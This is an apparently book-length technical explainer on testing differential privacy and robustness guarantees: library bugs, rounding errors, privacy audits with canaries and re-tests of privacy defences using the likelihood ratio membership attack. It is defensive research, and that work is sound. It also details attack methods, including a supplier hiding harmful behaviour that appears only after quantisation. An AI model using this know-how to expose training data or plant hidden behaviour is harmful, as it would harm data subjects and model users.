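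Comparing a program's output with the right answer does not work as a test of a private algorithm, because the output is random and a version with too little noise looks much like a correct one. An auditor can instead run the whole program many thousands of times and compare the distributions of its output, but this is slow for a complicated program, and a failure does not show which line is wrong.

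A method called Re:cord-play looks inside the program instead. It relies on the fact that private data should affect the result only through a few functions that add noise or make a random choice. The test has four steps.

1. The tester runs the program on one dataset and records every call to these functions, including the input, the settings and the random output.
2. The tester runs it again on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each function return the output recorded in the first run.
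3. The tester checks that the program called the same functions in the same order, and that every value meant to be independent of the private data stayed the same. Since the random outputs were identical, any difference must come from private data leaking around the noise.
4. The tester compares the inputs to each function across the two runs. They may differ, but by no more than the declared sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change a value before noise is added. The noise has to grow in proportion to it.

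Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds enough noise for a sensitivity of 1. With datasets of three and four records, the inputs to the noise function are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, which is more than 1, so the test fails and shows which call is faulty. The test needs only two runs, and a developer can repeat it automatically after every code change.

This version of the test assumes that the noise functions work correctly. A tester who does not want to assume this can use a second version, which runs each function separately many times on its two recorded inputs, estimates each function's privacy loss and adds up the losses. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole program.

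The errors were of three main kinds: the declared sensitivity was too low, the program added too little noise or undercounted the privacy budget it used, or private data influenced code that should have been independent of it.

| Kind of error | Library | What the code did |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity too low | SmartNoise | Limited extreme values, then calculated from the original data anyway, so one outlier could have an unlimited effect |
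| Sensitivity too low | Diffprivlib | Used only the lower end of a variable's range to calculate sensitivity |
| Sensitivity too low | Private-PGM | Declared less than the correct value of 4 |
| Too little noise | Synthcity | Added no noise at all under one combination of settings |
| Budget undercounted | MOSTLY AI | Ran two noisy analyses on the same column but counted the cost of one, so ε could be twice the reported value |
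| Leak around the noise | Diffprivlib | Read the list of possible labels from the private data, which reveals whether a rare label occurs |
| Leak around the noise | dpmm | Set the range of values from the largest one in the private data |
| Leak around the noise | Opacus | Calculated the divisor from the number of records |

These errors arose mostly where ordinary code prepares data for the noise function or uses its output. None of them required a new attack or a flaw in the theory. The Private-PGM error apparently appeared when someone moved the algorithm from the original research code, which had the right number. Later versions can therefore be wrong even when there is a published proof and the first version was correct.

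The audit shows how easily such errors occur, but not how many there are, because the researchers stopped testing each algorithm at the first bug. They found no bugs in the parts they tested of Google's library, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP and OpenDP. However, a clean result covers only the datasets and code paths that the test used. The test can miss an error that appears only with an unusual record or a rare random event. Developers also have to mark by hand the values that should stay the same, and may overlook one.

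### Rounding

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers store most numbers with limited precision in a format called floating point. A common version keeps about 16 significant digits. If a program using it adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶, the answer is 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ first and then adds 1, the answer is 1. Two computers that add up the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results.

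This affects robustness certificates. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change a model's output. Researchers have developed certificates against poisoning as well, but the simplest examples concern altered images. In randomised smoothing, the program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p of more than one half, no change to the image with an L2 norm below the following radius can alter the answer:

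*certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. On a small colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change every value by 0.02 and stay within this radius.

The program has to estimate p from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong even before any rounding error.

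Rounding can break certificates that have no chance of error in theory. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive. The exact distance from an image to the point where the label changes is the absolute value of the total divided by the length (Euclidean norm) of the weight vector. A certificate can guarantee that the label stays the same within exactly this distance, which leaves no margin, so the guarantee is false if the computer rounds the distance up even slightly.

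In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for images that were within the certified distance of an original image but that the running program labelled differently. They succeeded for up to 23% of images with a linear classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, and for up to 15% with a neural network. The certificates' mathematics was correct for exact arithmetic, but the program rounded its numbers.

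For a linear classifier, the attacker gains very little from this, because the images lie almost exactly at the certified limit and a slightly larger change would have fooled the classifier without contradicting the certificate. But people use certificates because they claim to rule out every attack within the limit, and even a few exceptions make that claim false.

A developer can repair the certificate by calculating with intervals. The program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounded outwards so that the exact value always lies between them, and certifies only the lowest possible distance. This takes at least twice as much arithmetic. The intervals also widen with every operation, so in a deep network the certified distance can become much smaller than the true one. The calculation has to allow for the order in which the deployed program adds numbers, because a certificate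 for one order may not hold for another.

Differential privacy has the same weakness, because its noise is also rounded. Suppose the exact answer is 3.0 with a person's record and 3.1 without it, and the noise comes only in multiples of 0.25. An output of 3.25 is then possible only with the record, so it reveals that the person is in the data, however wide the noise is. Real generators have much finer steps, but similar gaps can remain. Cebere and colleagues list rounding and poor sources of randomness among the known causes of broken guarantees.

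They also tested how libraries handle infinite values and "NaN", the code a computer stores when a calculation has no valid answer. Any comparison with NaN comes out false, so an instruction to reduce every value above 100 leaves NaN unchanged. If the program then adds up the column, the total is NaN, and adding noise doesn't change that. Anyone who sees the result knows that the record containing NaN was in the data. Of the libraries they tested for this, only Google's handled such values correctly every time, by removing them or stopping before it had used any of the privacy budget.

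### Compressing a model after testing it

Developers often test a model at full precision and then quantise it, rounding its parameters to save memory. If the allowed values are 0.25 apart, every parameter between 0.375 and 0.625 becomes 0.5. Each change is small, but a large model has billions of parameters, and the changes can add up. Developers usually check that the quantised model still does ordinary tasks well, but this is weak evidence of how it handles rare inputs, such as an attack that the original model only just resisted.

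An adversary can also exploit the rounding, as in the attack that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Many full-precision models round to the same compressed model, so a supplier can look for one that behaves well in tests but becomes harmful when a customer compresses it.

Whether a guarantee still holds after compression depends on what it covers. A robustness certificate describes how one particular model responds to inputs, so it has to be calculated again for the compressed version. A proof of differential privacy still holds if the compression rounds the parameters without using the training data. Some compression methods use sample records to decide how to round. If those records come from the sensitive data, the original proof does not cover what the rounding reveals about them.

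The evaluator also has to repeat the attacks on the compressed model and choose them with care. If the compressed model rounds both its parameters and the values passed between its layers, its gradient may vanish, as it did with thermometer encoding. Gradient attacks would then fail even though the weakness remained, and compression would seem to have made the model safer.

### What formal verification can rule out

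Formal verification can show, within limits, that code has no errors, whereas testing can only find errors. For differential privacy, the developer usually writes the program in a special language that tracks the sensitivity of every value. A count has a sensitivity of 1, and doubling it gives a sensitivity of 2. If the developer adds only enough noise for a sensitivity of 1, as in the earlier example, the language rejects the program before it runs. The check covers all datasets and all paths through the code, including unusual ones that a test might miss. It would rule out most of the errors that the audit found in the 12 libraries.

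The guarantee still depends on how accurately the verified description matches what runs. If the language treats numbers as exact, the program can leak information through rounding. If the description assumes Poisson sampling but another program supplies shuffled batches, the guarantee is wrong even though the verified part is correct. Cebere and colleagues discuss a similar limit for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a particular algorithm without revealing the data. Such a proof does not establish that the algorithm satisfies its stated ε.

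According to Cebere and colleagues, developers have rarely used formal verification. They would have to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite programs that already work, and the rewritten programs are hard to connect to the mainstream tools that the rest of their system depends on.

Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics restrict developers to combining functions that experts have checked, and calculate the sensitivity and the noise automatically. This prevents many common errors without requiring a new programming language, but developers still have to rewrite existing systems to fit the library. Cebere and colleagues recommend such libraries wherever a system's design allows it, and intend their own test for the many other systems.

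## Measuring privacy leakage by audit

A privacy audit lets a developer test a whole training program without checking every line. The auditor trains some models with a canary (a planted record) in the data and others without it, then measures how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. If the attack does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false, whether the mistake is in the proof or in the code.

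### Turning the limit round

A proof of differential privacy supplies ε and so limits the attack: the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. An auditor measures the two rates and solves for ε instead:

*ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)*

The true positive rate is the share of models trained with the canary that the attack identifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without the canary that the attack wrongly identifies as trained with it. If the rates are 30% and 2%, and δ is tiny, ε is at least ln 15, or about 2.7.

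The auditor can only estimate the attack's true and false positive rates, and chance can distort the estimates. Suppose the attack picks out one model trained with the canary and none trained without it. The estimated false positive rate is then zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε from a single correct guess. Auditors therefore use the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are consistent with the counts at a chosen confidence level. They usually calculate these with the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives exact confidence intervals for proportions.

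### Backpropagation clipping

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used an audit to find a serious bug in a new training method called backpropagation clipping. DP-SGD clips each record's finished gradient, whereas the new method limits the gradient by clipping the signals that pass forwards and backwards through each layer. Its designers reported 98.9% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a far smaller ε than earlier methods needed.

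The audit had four steps.

1. The auditors tried 25 mislabelled images as canaries, training 1,000 models with each, and kept the one that leaked most. They put a checkerboard pattern in its corner to make it more distinctive.
2. They trained another 2,000 models, half with the canary, to choose a threshold. The attack would guess "trained with the canary" whenever a model's loss on the canary was below 2.64.
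3. They threw away all these models, because a canary and threshold chosen for doing well on certain models will look better on them than on new ones.
4. They trained 100,000 new models on MNIST and 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary, and counted how many fell below the threshold.

The audit produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives, a ratio of about 28, which suggests an ε of 3.34. Confidence intervals put the true positive rate at 4.491% or more and the false positive rate at 0.274% or less. These bounds certify that ε is above 2.79, with less than a one in ten billion chance of error. If ε had been 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.274% would have allowed a true positive rate of only about 0.34%.

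The cause was a mistake about the batch size, which was 4,096. The program averaged the loss over the batch, so each record's contribution had already been divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it to at most 0.01. But the programmers had calculated the noise as if clipping came before the division, which would have limited each record's effect on the average to 0.01 / 4,096. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small.

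A simple check of the gradient's length would have caught this mistake. The gradient for a batch should never be longer than the batch size multiplied by the most one record can contribute, but in this program it was. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. The designers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, but the correction makes the model much less accurate.

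An audit can refute a privacy claim but not confirm one. Its confidence level describes how sure the auditor is of the lower bound, and does not cover canaries and attacks that the auditor did not try. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their own canary had revealed nothing, another might still have done so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a survey of the field by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), therefore overstates what an audit shows when it says that if no violation is found, users can be assured at some confidence level that the program keeps its guarantee.

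### How many models an audit needs

Finding a large bug can take little computation. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim of ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence, a test that would take about eight hours on one graphics processor. Certifying a large ε takes far more models, even with a perfect attack.

Suppose an auditor trains n models on each dataset, and an attack correctly identifies which dataset each model was trained on. With no false positives in n attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 3/n, by the same rule as for the 300 clean tests at the start. Likewise, the true positive rate is at least about 1 − 3/n, so the largest ε the audit can certify is about ln(n/3).

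| Models trained on each dataset | Highest plausible false positive rate | Largest ε a perfect attack can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 |
| 9,000 | 0.033% | 8.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 10.4 |

(Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, give 5.6 for 1,000 trials, which matches a slightly stricter confidence interval.)

Modi and colleagues point out that this ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of models. Raising it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many models. Real attacks also make errors, so they certify less than the ceiling.

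This method is therefore impractical for large models. Certifying an ε of 8 would take at least 18,000 training runs. Even refuting a claim of ε = 2, such as the one for VaultGemma, would require an auditor with a perfect attack to train 24 models on each of the two datasets, or 48 complete pretraining runs of a billion-parameter model.

### Many canaries in one run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit a program by training a single model. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for instance by the model's loss on it, and guesses that those with the strongest signs of membership were included and those with the weakest were not. The auditor can decline to guess about the rest.

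If δ is negligible, an adversary's chance of being right on each guess is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 88% for ε = 2. Too many correct guesses therefore show that the claimed ε is too low. For example, if an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, the raw estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or 2.2. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 83.6%, so ε is at least about 1.6.

This calculation was hard to justify because all the canaries influence the same model, so the guesses are not independent in the way that separate training runs are. Steinke and colleagues proved that it is valid if an independent coin flip decides whether each canary is included. Apart from a small correction for δ, if an algorithm satisfies the claimed ε, an attacker is no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than the same number of independent coins are to produce that many heads, when each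 lands heads with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A perfect score on 1,000 guesses in one run would therefore certify a lower bound on ε of about 5.8, the same as a perfect attack on 2,000 separately trained models.

In practice, audits certify lower bounds on ε that fall well short of the proven upper bounds. Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a proven ε of 4 and certified a lower bound of 1.8. They could see every intermediate model, and the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%. In a 2025 survey by Annamalai and colleagues, the best one-run audit of DP-SGD certified about 4.5 where the proven value was 8.

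*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) proves that part of this shortfall is unavoidable. It describes three simple algorithms that have no finite ε, yet a one-run auditor can do little better than guess on them.

- One algorithm picks a record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns about that record but nothing about the others, and a single correct guess is too little evidence to certify anything.
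- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If the probability is 1%, the auditor can expect to guess right 50.5% of the time, because the one run will probably be harmless.
- The last reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who already knew about all the canaries but one could work out the last with certainty, and differential privacy has to protect against such a person. The auditor doesn't know any of the coin flips, so the answer says nothing about any particular canary.

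With enough separate training runs, a conventional audit would detect the leakage in all three cases. Keinan and colleagues proved that a one-run audit's estimate approaches the true ε only if, as the auditor adds canaries, the number that leak almost as much as the worst case in that run keeps growing. Declining to guess helps when only some canaries leak, but not in the other two cases.

DP-SGD has a version of the odd-or-even problem because it adds gradients together, so one canary's contribution can hide another's. An auditor who controls the gradients can avoid this by giving each canary its own coordinate, but can then use no more canaries than there are parameters. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters and an ε of 2. With 100 guesses, they certified an ε of 0.49 on average with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. An auditor who got 88 of the 100 guesses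 right, the most that ε = 2 allows on average, would have certified about 1.5, so the small number of guesses accounts for only part of the gap between the certified values and 2.

They also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, so that the auditor can subtract that canary's effect before guessing about the next one. In a simulation with a single training step, this certified more leakage than the ordinary method, and adding canaries to a coordinate kept improving the result. The simulations illustrate the theory but do not show how well the method would work on a real model.

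### What the auditor can see and control

In the standard proof for DP-SGD, the adversary sees the model after every update and can choose the gradient a record contributes. Most outsiders can at most add an ordinary record to the training data. Annamalai and colleagues sorted published audits of DP-SGD by what the auditor could see and do, and examined whether the audits were tight, meaning that they certified an ε close to the proven one.

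| What the auditor plants | Auditor sees every intermediate model | Auditor sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen gradient at each update | Tight | Not tight |
| An ordinary training record | Not tight | Far from tight, except for simple logistic regression |

The tight audits in the first cell show that the standard proof does not overstate what its assumed adversary could learn. These audits either used more than one training run or examined each update separately.

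There are two possible explanations when a weaker auditor measures less leakage. The final model may actually leak less, because the noise added in later updates hides what happened earlier. Or it may leak just as much, but in a way that the auditor's attack does not detect. The proof cannot settle this, because its bound is the same whether or not the developer keeps the intermediate models secret.

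The right kind of access depends on the audit's purpose. To find bugs, an auditor should have all the access that the proof allows, since a correct program must withstand attacks that use it. To estimate the risk from outsiders, an auditor should have only the access they would have, but the result is then little evidence of whether the code is correct.

Researchers also disagree about how tight audits with weak access have been. Some of these audits plant a record and see only the final model. Annamalai and colleagues call such audits far from tight, while Modi and colleagues describe some of them as nearly tight. Part of the disagreement may come from how auditors calculate their figures, where Modi and colleagues identify two common shortcuts.

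In the first shortcut, the auditor tries many thresholds on a set of models and reports the best result from those same models. This is like testing 100 coins and reporting the one that landed heads most often. The second shortcut is to assume that the attack's two error rates follow a curve from a known family based on the bell curve, so one measured point determines the rest. Modi and colleagues proved that this assumption can be false when the program samples its batches randomly or reveals only the final model, both of which are usual. In their experiments, choosing the threshold on separate models often reduced the audited ε by a factor of 3 to 10. A reader therefore needs to know how the auditor calculated ε before calling an audit tight.

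### Audits of language models

An audit would be most useful for language models, but these are also the systems for which repeated training is least practical. The test of VaultGemma on repeated passages was not an audit in this sense, because the researchers did not know which passages were in the training data and so could not calculate a true or false positive rate.

A developer could run a proper one-run audit by planting canaries before pretraining, but could not add this test after training had finished. Suppose Google had prepared 1,000 invented text sequences for VaultGemma and flipped a coin to decide whether to include each one. If an auditor later guessed correctly for 900 of them, this would refute the claim of ε = 2 with 95% confidence, because a model trained with that guarantee should allow at most about 880 correct guesses on average. If the auditor guessed correctly for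 700, the audit would show that ε is at least about 0.7, which is consistent with the claim.

The choice of canaries matters a great deal, and Annamalai and colleagues cite recent work that designs them specifically for language models. Liu and Xiong point out that canaries taken from real data resemble each other, so each one affects the model's behaviour on the rest. Existing one-run methods make this worse by ranking all the canaries against each other. Liu and Xiong's method, UniAud, uses unrelated synthetic canaries and judges each one separately. The model trains on a matching task used only to record which canaries were included.

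Liu and Xiong report that UniAud needs only one run and access to the model's outputs, yet equals the best results from audits with thousands of runs, on both image and language tasks. This makes it a promising way to check that a training program clips and adds noise correctly. But the matching task replaces the ordinary training data, so the result does not show how much a model trained on real text leaks. To measure that, they propose a second version that trains the model on its normal task and the matching task together, which makes the model slightly less useful.

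### A filter that leaves audits little to find

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues presented a version of DP-SGD that keeps the proven ε but reduces the audited ε to almost zero. After each pass through the data, it scores every remaining record, usually by the largest value in the record's gradient, and drops the highest-scoring records from the rest of training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it dropped five records from each of the ten classes per pass. Over 100 passes, this removed 5,000 images from each dataset, or 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

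Filtering can invalidate a privacy proof, as deduplication does, because one record can affect whether many others stay. This filter avoids the problem by scoring each record using only the record itself and the privately trained model, and by always removing the same number of records. Suppose a dataset has records scoring 5, 4, 2 and 1, and its neighbour has an extra record scoring 9. Removing the top two leaves 2 and 1 in the first dataset, and 4, 2 and 1 in the second. The filtered datasets still differ by one record, so the original proof applies to the next round of training.

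The researchers trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without it for each audit, and the auditor saw only the final models. The table gives results for a proven ε of 10.

| Canary | Dataset | Audited ε, ordinary DP-SGD | Audited ε with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Adversarial example | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
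| Adversarial example | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data (ClipBKD) | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data (ClipBKD) | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter usually reduced accuracy only slightly. In the blank-image test, accuracy fell from 98.64% to 97.89%, though on a dataset of shopping records it fell by more than four percentage points at the same ε.

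These figures use both of the shortcuts described above. The researchers argue that this is unfavourable to their own method, because the shortcuts tend to raise the audited ε, which was still often zero. But the shortcuts also inflate the figures for ordinary DP-SGD. When the researchers chose the threshold on separate models and made no assumption about the curve, the 3.71 for the blank image fell to between 0.07 and 0.67, depending on how they divided the models. The filtered version stayed at zero. With 400 models, the stricter audit therefore detected very little leakage from ordinary DP-SGD and none from the filtered version.

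The strict audits also could not have come near the proven value. With 200 models on each dataset, even a perfect attack could certify only 4.2, and setting some models aside to choose the threshold lowers that limit further. The researchers repeated the blank-image audit with 1,000 models in total. The strict figures for ordinary DP-SGD rose to between 0.13 and 1.16, while those for the filtered version were still zero.

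### Better privacy or blind audits?

Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the result. The filtered program may leak much less than its proof allows, or current audits may be unable to detect what it leaks.

There is good evidence that the filter protects the canaries it catches, because it removes them before the model has much chance to memorise them. The researchers also tried to design an image that would escape the filter but remain easy to detect in the finished model. Their best attempt lasted about 17 of the 100 passes on average, compared with about 6 for an image designed without regard to the filter, and it never lasted all 100. A full audit with the longest-lasting image still gave a leakage estimate of zero.

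They also checked whether removing the most exposed records had put other records at risk, which earlier researchers had found can happen. They trained 1,000 models and audited every ordinary image in the MNIST training set. No image leaked nearly as much as the canary had without the filter.

The audit may miss leakage that the filter does not prevent. Auditors plant canaries that stand out, because such records are easiest to detect, and the filter removes records that stand out. A record that looked ordinary to the filter but still left a recognisable trace would stay in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers planted 500 mislabelled images at once, and the filter caught only about three quarters of them. The audited ε for the whole group fell from 3.54 to 2.67, a much smaller reduction than for single canaries.

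An attacker who controls the gradients can do more. The researchers planted 500 canaries whose gradients were just too small for the filter to remove, and the audited ε for the group was 27.26 with or without the filter. They then planted two groups whose gradients cancelled out. The audited ε was 4.43 under ordinary DP-SGD but 27.26 with the filter, because the filter removed one group and exposed the other. The filter can therefore make leakage worse on some data, but the attacker needed to know the filter's settings, and the researchers could not reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary images. These figures do not contradict the proven ε of 10, which applies to a single record. The limit for a group of hundreds is much higher.

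Finding a canary that passed the filter and leaked heavily, even when the auditor could see only the final model, would help decide between the explanations. It would show that current audits had missed something. To certify a high ε, the auditor would need to choose the attack using one set of models and then test it on enough newly trained ones.

Auditors could also remove the noise from the filtered program and repeat the audit. If the result were still near zero, the audit could not distinguish a private program from one with no proven privacy. It would also miss a bug like the one in backpropagation clipping. The researchers ran one similar experiment, in which they used the filter without differential privacy and planted 500 mislabelled images. An attack that saw only the model's predicted labels had a true positive rate of 0.95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is a low success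 rate for a program with no proven limit on its leakage, which suggests the filter alone can defeat some attacks.

Neither test could establish that privacy had improved for every record, because failed attacks don't put an upper limit on leakage. Establishing that would require a new proof that assumes the adversary sees only the final model and can plant only ordinary records. Modi and colleagues hope that repeated failures to audit an algorithm will encourage theorists to look for such proofs.

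They also propose the audited ε as a goal for designers, alongside the proven ε. This could encourage auditors to invent better attacks, but it also gives designers a reason to adjust their methods until the known attacks stop working, as happened with image defences. Until someone finds a stronger proof, a developer who uses the filter can claim only the proven ε of 10.

The filter can also remove far more of the unusual examples than of the common ones, a drawback that neither ε measures. In a test on coloured digits where 95% of each class had one colour, it removed 21% to 28% of the images in the rarer colour but less than 1% of the others. When the rarer colour made up 0.5% of each class, the filter removed every image in that colour. People with unusual records may therefore gain privacy because the model learns almost nothing from them, which may also make it work less well for them.

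## Testing privacy defences that come without a proof

When an audit finds nothing, a developer who used DP-SGD still has the proven privacy bound, ε. Many other privacy defences have no proven limit on leakage, so the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed. Developers use them because strong proven privacy reduces accuracy so much. A defence that kept a model accurate and stopped every realistic attack would be worth having even without a proof.

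Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, accept this reasoning. They point out that cryptographers prefer the standard cipher AES, which has no security proof, to much slower schemes that have one. But people trust AES because it has withstood years of expert attack. Unproven privacy defences need comparably serious testing, and the paper found that they rarely get it.

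### The likelihood ratio attack

The usual tool for a serious test is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues built in 2021. It is stronger than simpler attacks, which compare the model's loss on every record with a single threshold, even though some records are harder than others. A model can be very confident about an ordinary photograph it has never seen, and less confident about an odd one it trained on. LiRA therefore estimates what loss to expect for each record separately.

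1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the target record and half do not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities do not.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
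4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

*score = likelihood if the record was in the training data / likelihood if it was not*

Suppose the first curve for an odd photograph has a mean of 4 (a probability of 98%) and the second a mean of 1 (73%), both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's value is 3.5 (97%), the score is e³, or about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For an easy photograph, the means might be 7 and 6.5, with the same standard deviation. A value of 6.5 (99.85%) then gives a score of 0.88, which is slight evidence against membership. The model is more confident about the easy photograph, so an attack with a single confidence threshold would wrongly rank it as the more likely member.

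The same shadow models can be used to test every record, because each record is in a random half of the training sets. Carlini, Chien and colleagues used 256 of them against a CIFAR-10 classifier, at about six minutes each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA had a true positive rate of 8.4%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack. A version that needs less computation, which trains only models without the target record, found at most a fifth fewer members. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false positive rates when the attacker sees only a model's outputs.

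### A defence that exposes one person

Aerni and colleagues found three faults in the usual tests of privacy defences that come without a proof. Evaluators average the attack's success over a whole dataset. They use weak attacks, or strong ones that they have not adapted to the defence. They also compare the defence with a poor version of DP-SGD.

Averaging remains a problem even when evaluators report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because that figure is still the share of all members that the attack finds. The researchers show what this average can hide by imagining a defence called "name and shame", which publishes only whether one particular person is in the training set. It gives perfect privacy to everyone except that person, who has none.

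A typical test uses 50,000 records and trains on a random half of them. In half of the training runs the exposed person is a member, and the attacker then finds one more of the 25,000 members than guessing would. Averaged over many runs, the gain is one in 50,000:

*true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1 / number of records*

That is 0.002 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would score at most 0.102%, where pure guessing scores 0.1%, so the defence would pass easily. Testing on a million records would make it look better still, with a gain of at most 0.0001 points, though nothing would have changed for the exposed person. Measured on that person alone, the attack has a true positive rate of 100% and no false positives. (This defence fails the definition of differential privacy for the same reason as the copying filter.)

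Aerni and colleagues found the same pattern, though less extreme, in real classifiers. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members across the dataset, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or unusual (a boat on land).

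Training 20,000 models for every new defence is impractical, so the researchers planted 500 canaries designed to leak about as much as the most exposed real record. They trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. One guess per canary per model gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means 16 false alarms, which is enough to measure. Mislabelled images made good canaries for ordinary classifiers. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead would have given a true positive rate of only 63%, because the risk falls steeply after the first few images.

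### Five defences tested again

The researchers rebuilt five defences. If a defence had adjustable settings, they tuned them for the best privacy while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher.

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence values with random ones that keep only the order of the labels.
- RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the average loss below a chosen level.
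- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from their predictions, using for each record only models that did not train on it.
- DFKD trains a model on the private data, uses it to generate synthetic images, and trains a second model only on those.
- SSL (self-supervised learning) learns mostly from images without labels. It is not primarily a privacy defence, but the researchers included two versions, SimCLR and MoCo, because standard attacks suit it badly.

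A privacy defence has to be tested with an attack that suits it. The LiRA attack, for example, relies on the model's confidence values, which the HAMP defence scrambles. When the researchers switched to an attack based only on whether the model correctly labels shifted and mirrored copies of an image, they found almost three times as many of the training examples.

The canaries also have to suit the defence being tested. SSL largely ignores labels, so a mislabelled image is no more exposed than any other, and the researchers instead planted photographs from a different collection. For SELENA, the designers had proved that the 25 models reveal nothing about a record to someone who queries them on that record. But the final model also learns from their predictions on similar records. If a mislabelled image of a bird has a near-copy in the data, some of the models used to predict the copy's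 label will have trained on the mislabelled original, and the final model can learn the wrong label from them. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a true positive rate of 13.8%, and adding near-copies raised it to 52.7%. CIFAR-10 contains some such pairs, although SELENA's designers had thought them unlikely.

The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, first for ordinary LiRA on randomly chosen images and then for adapted attacks on canaries.

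| Defence | Accuracy | Standard test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
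| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD looked the most private of the five defences in the standard test but was the second least private in the stronger one. The labels that the first model gives to the synthetic images carry information about its training data, even though the images do not look like the originals. Some earlier papers had argued that methods of this kind protect privacy because of this difference in appearance.

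Some of the increase for SSL occurred because the stronger test let the attacker inspect the model's internals. All the results come from one dataset, and the canaries stand in for its most exposed records, so we can infer little from the last column about a typical photograph. The column is still enough to refute the claim that these defences protect everyone.

### Why DP-SGD did best with a meaningless guarantee

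None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD baseline with accuracy above 80%. Evaluators usually run the original algorithm without later improvements and require an ε of about 8 or less, which is odd because the new defence doesn't guarantee any ε. Aerni and colleagues instead reduced the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the other defences. The proven ε was then above 3,000 for the medium-accuracy version and above 100 million for the high-accuracy version. Values this large don't rule out any attack, but both versions still leaked far less than any of the five defences.

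A proven ε is an upper bound, so a model with a large one may still leak little, and the attacker in these tests had far less access than the proof assumes. For the medium version, the measured rates of 2.7% and 0.1% give a raw lower bound on ε of ln 27, or about 3.3. The true value lies between that and the proven figure in the thousands.

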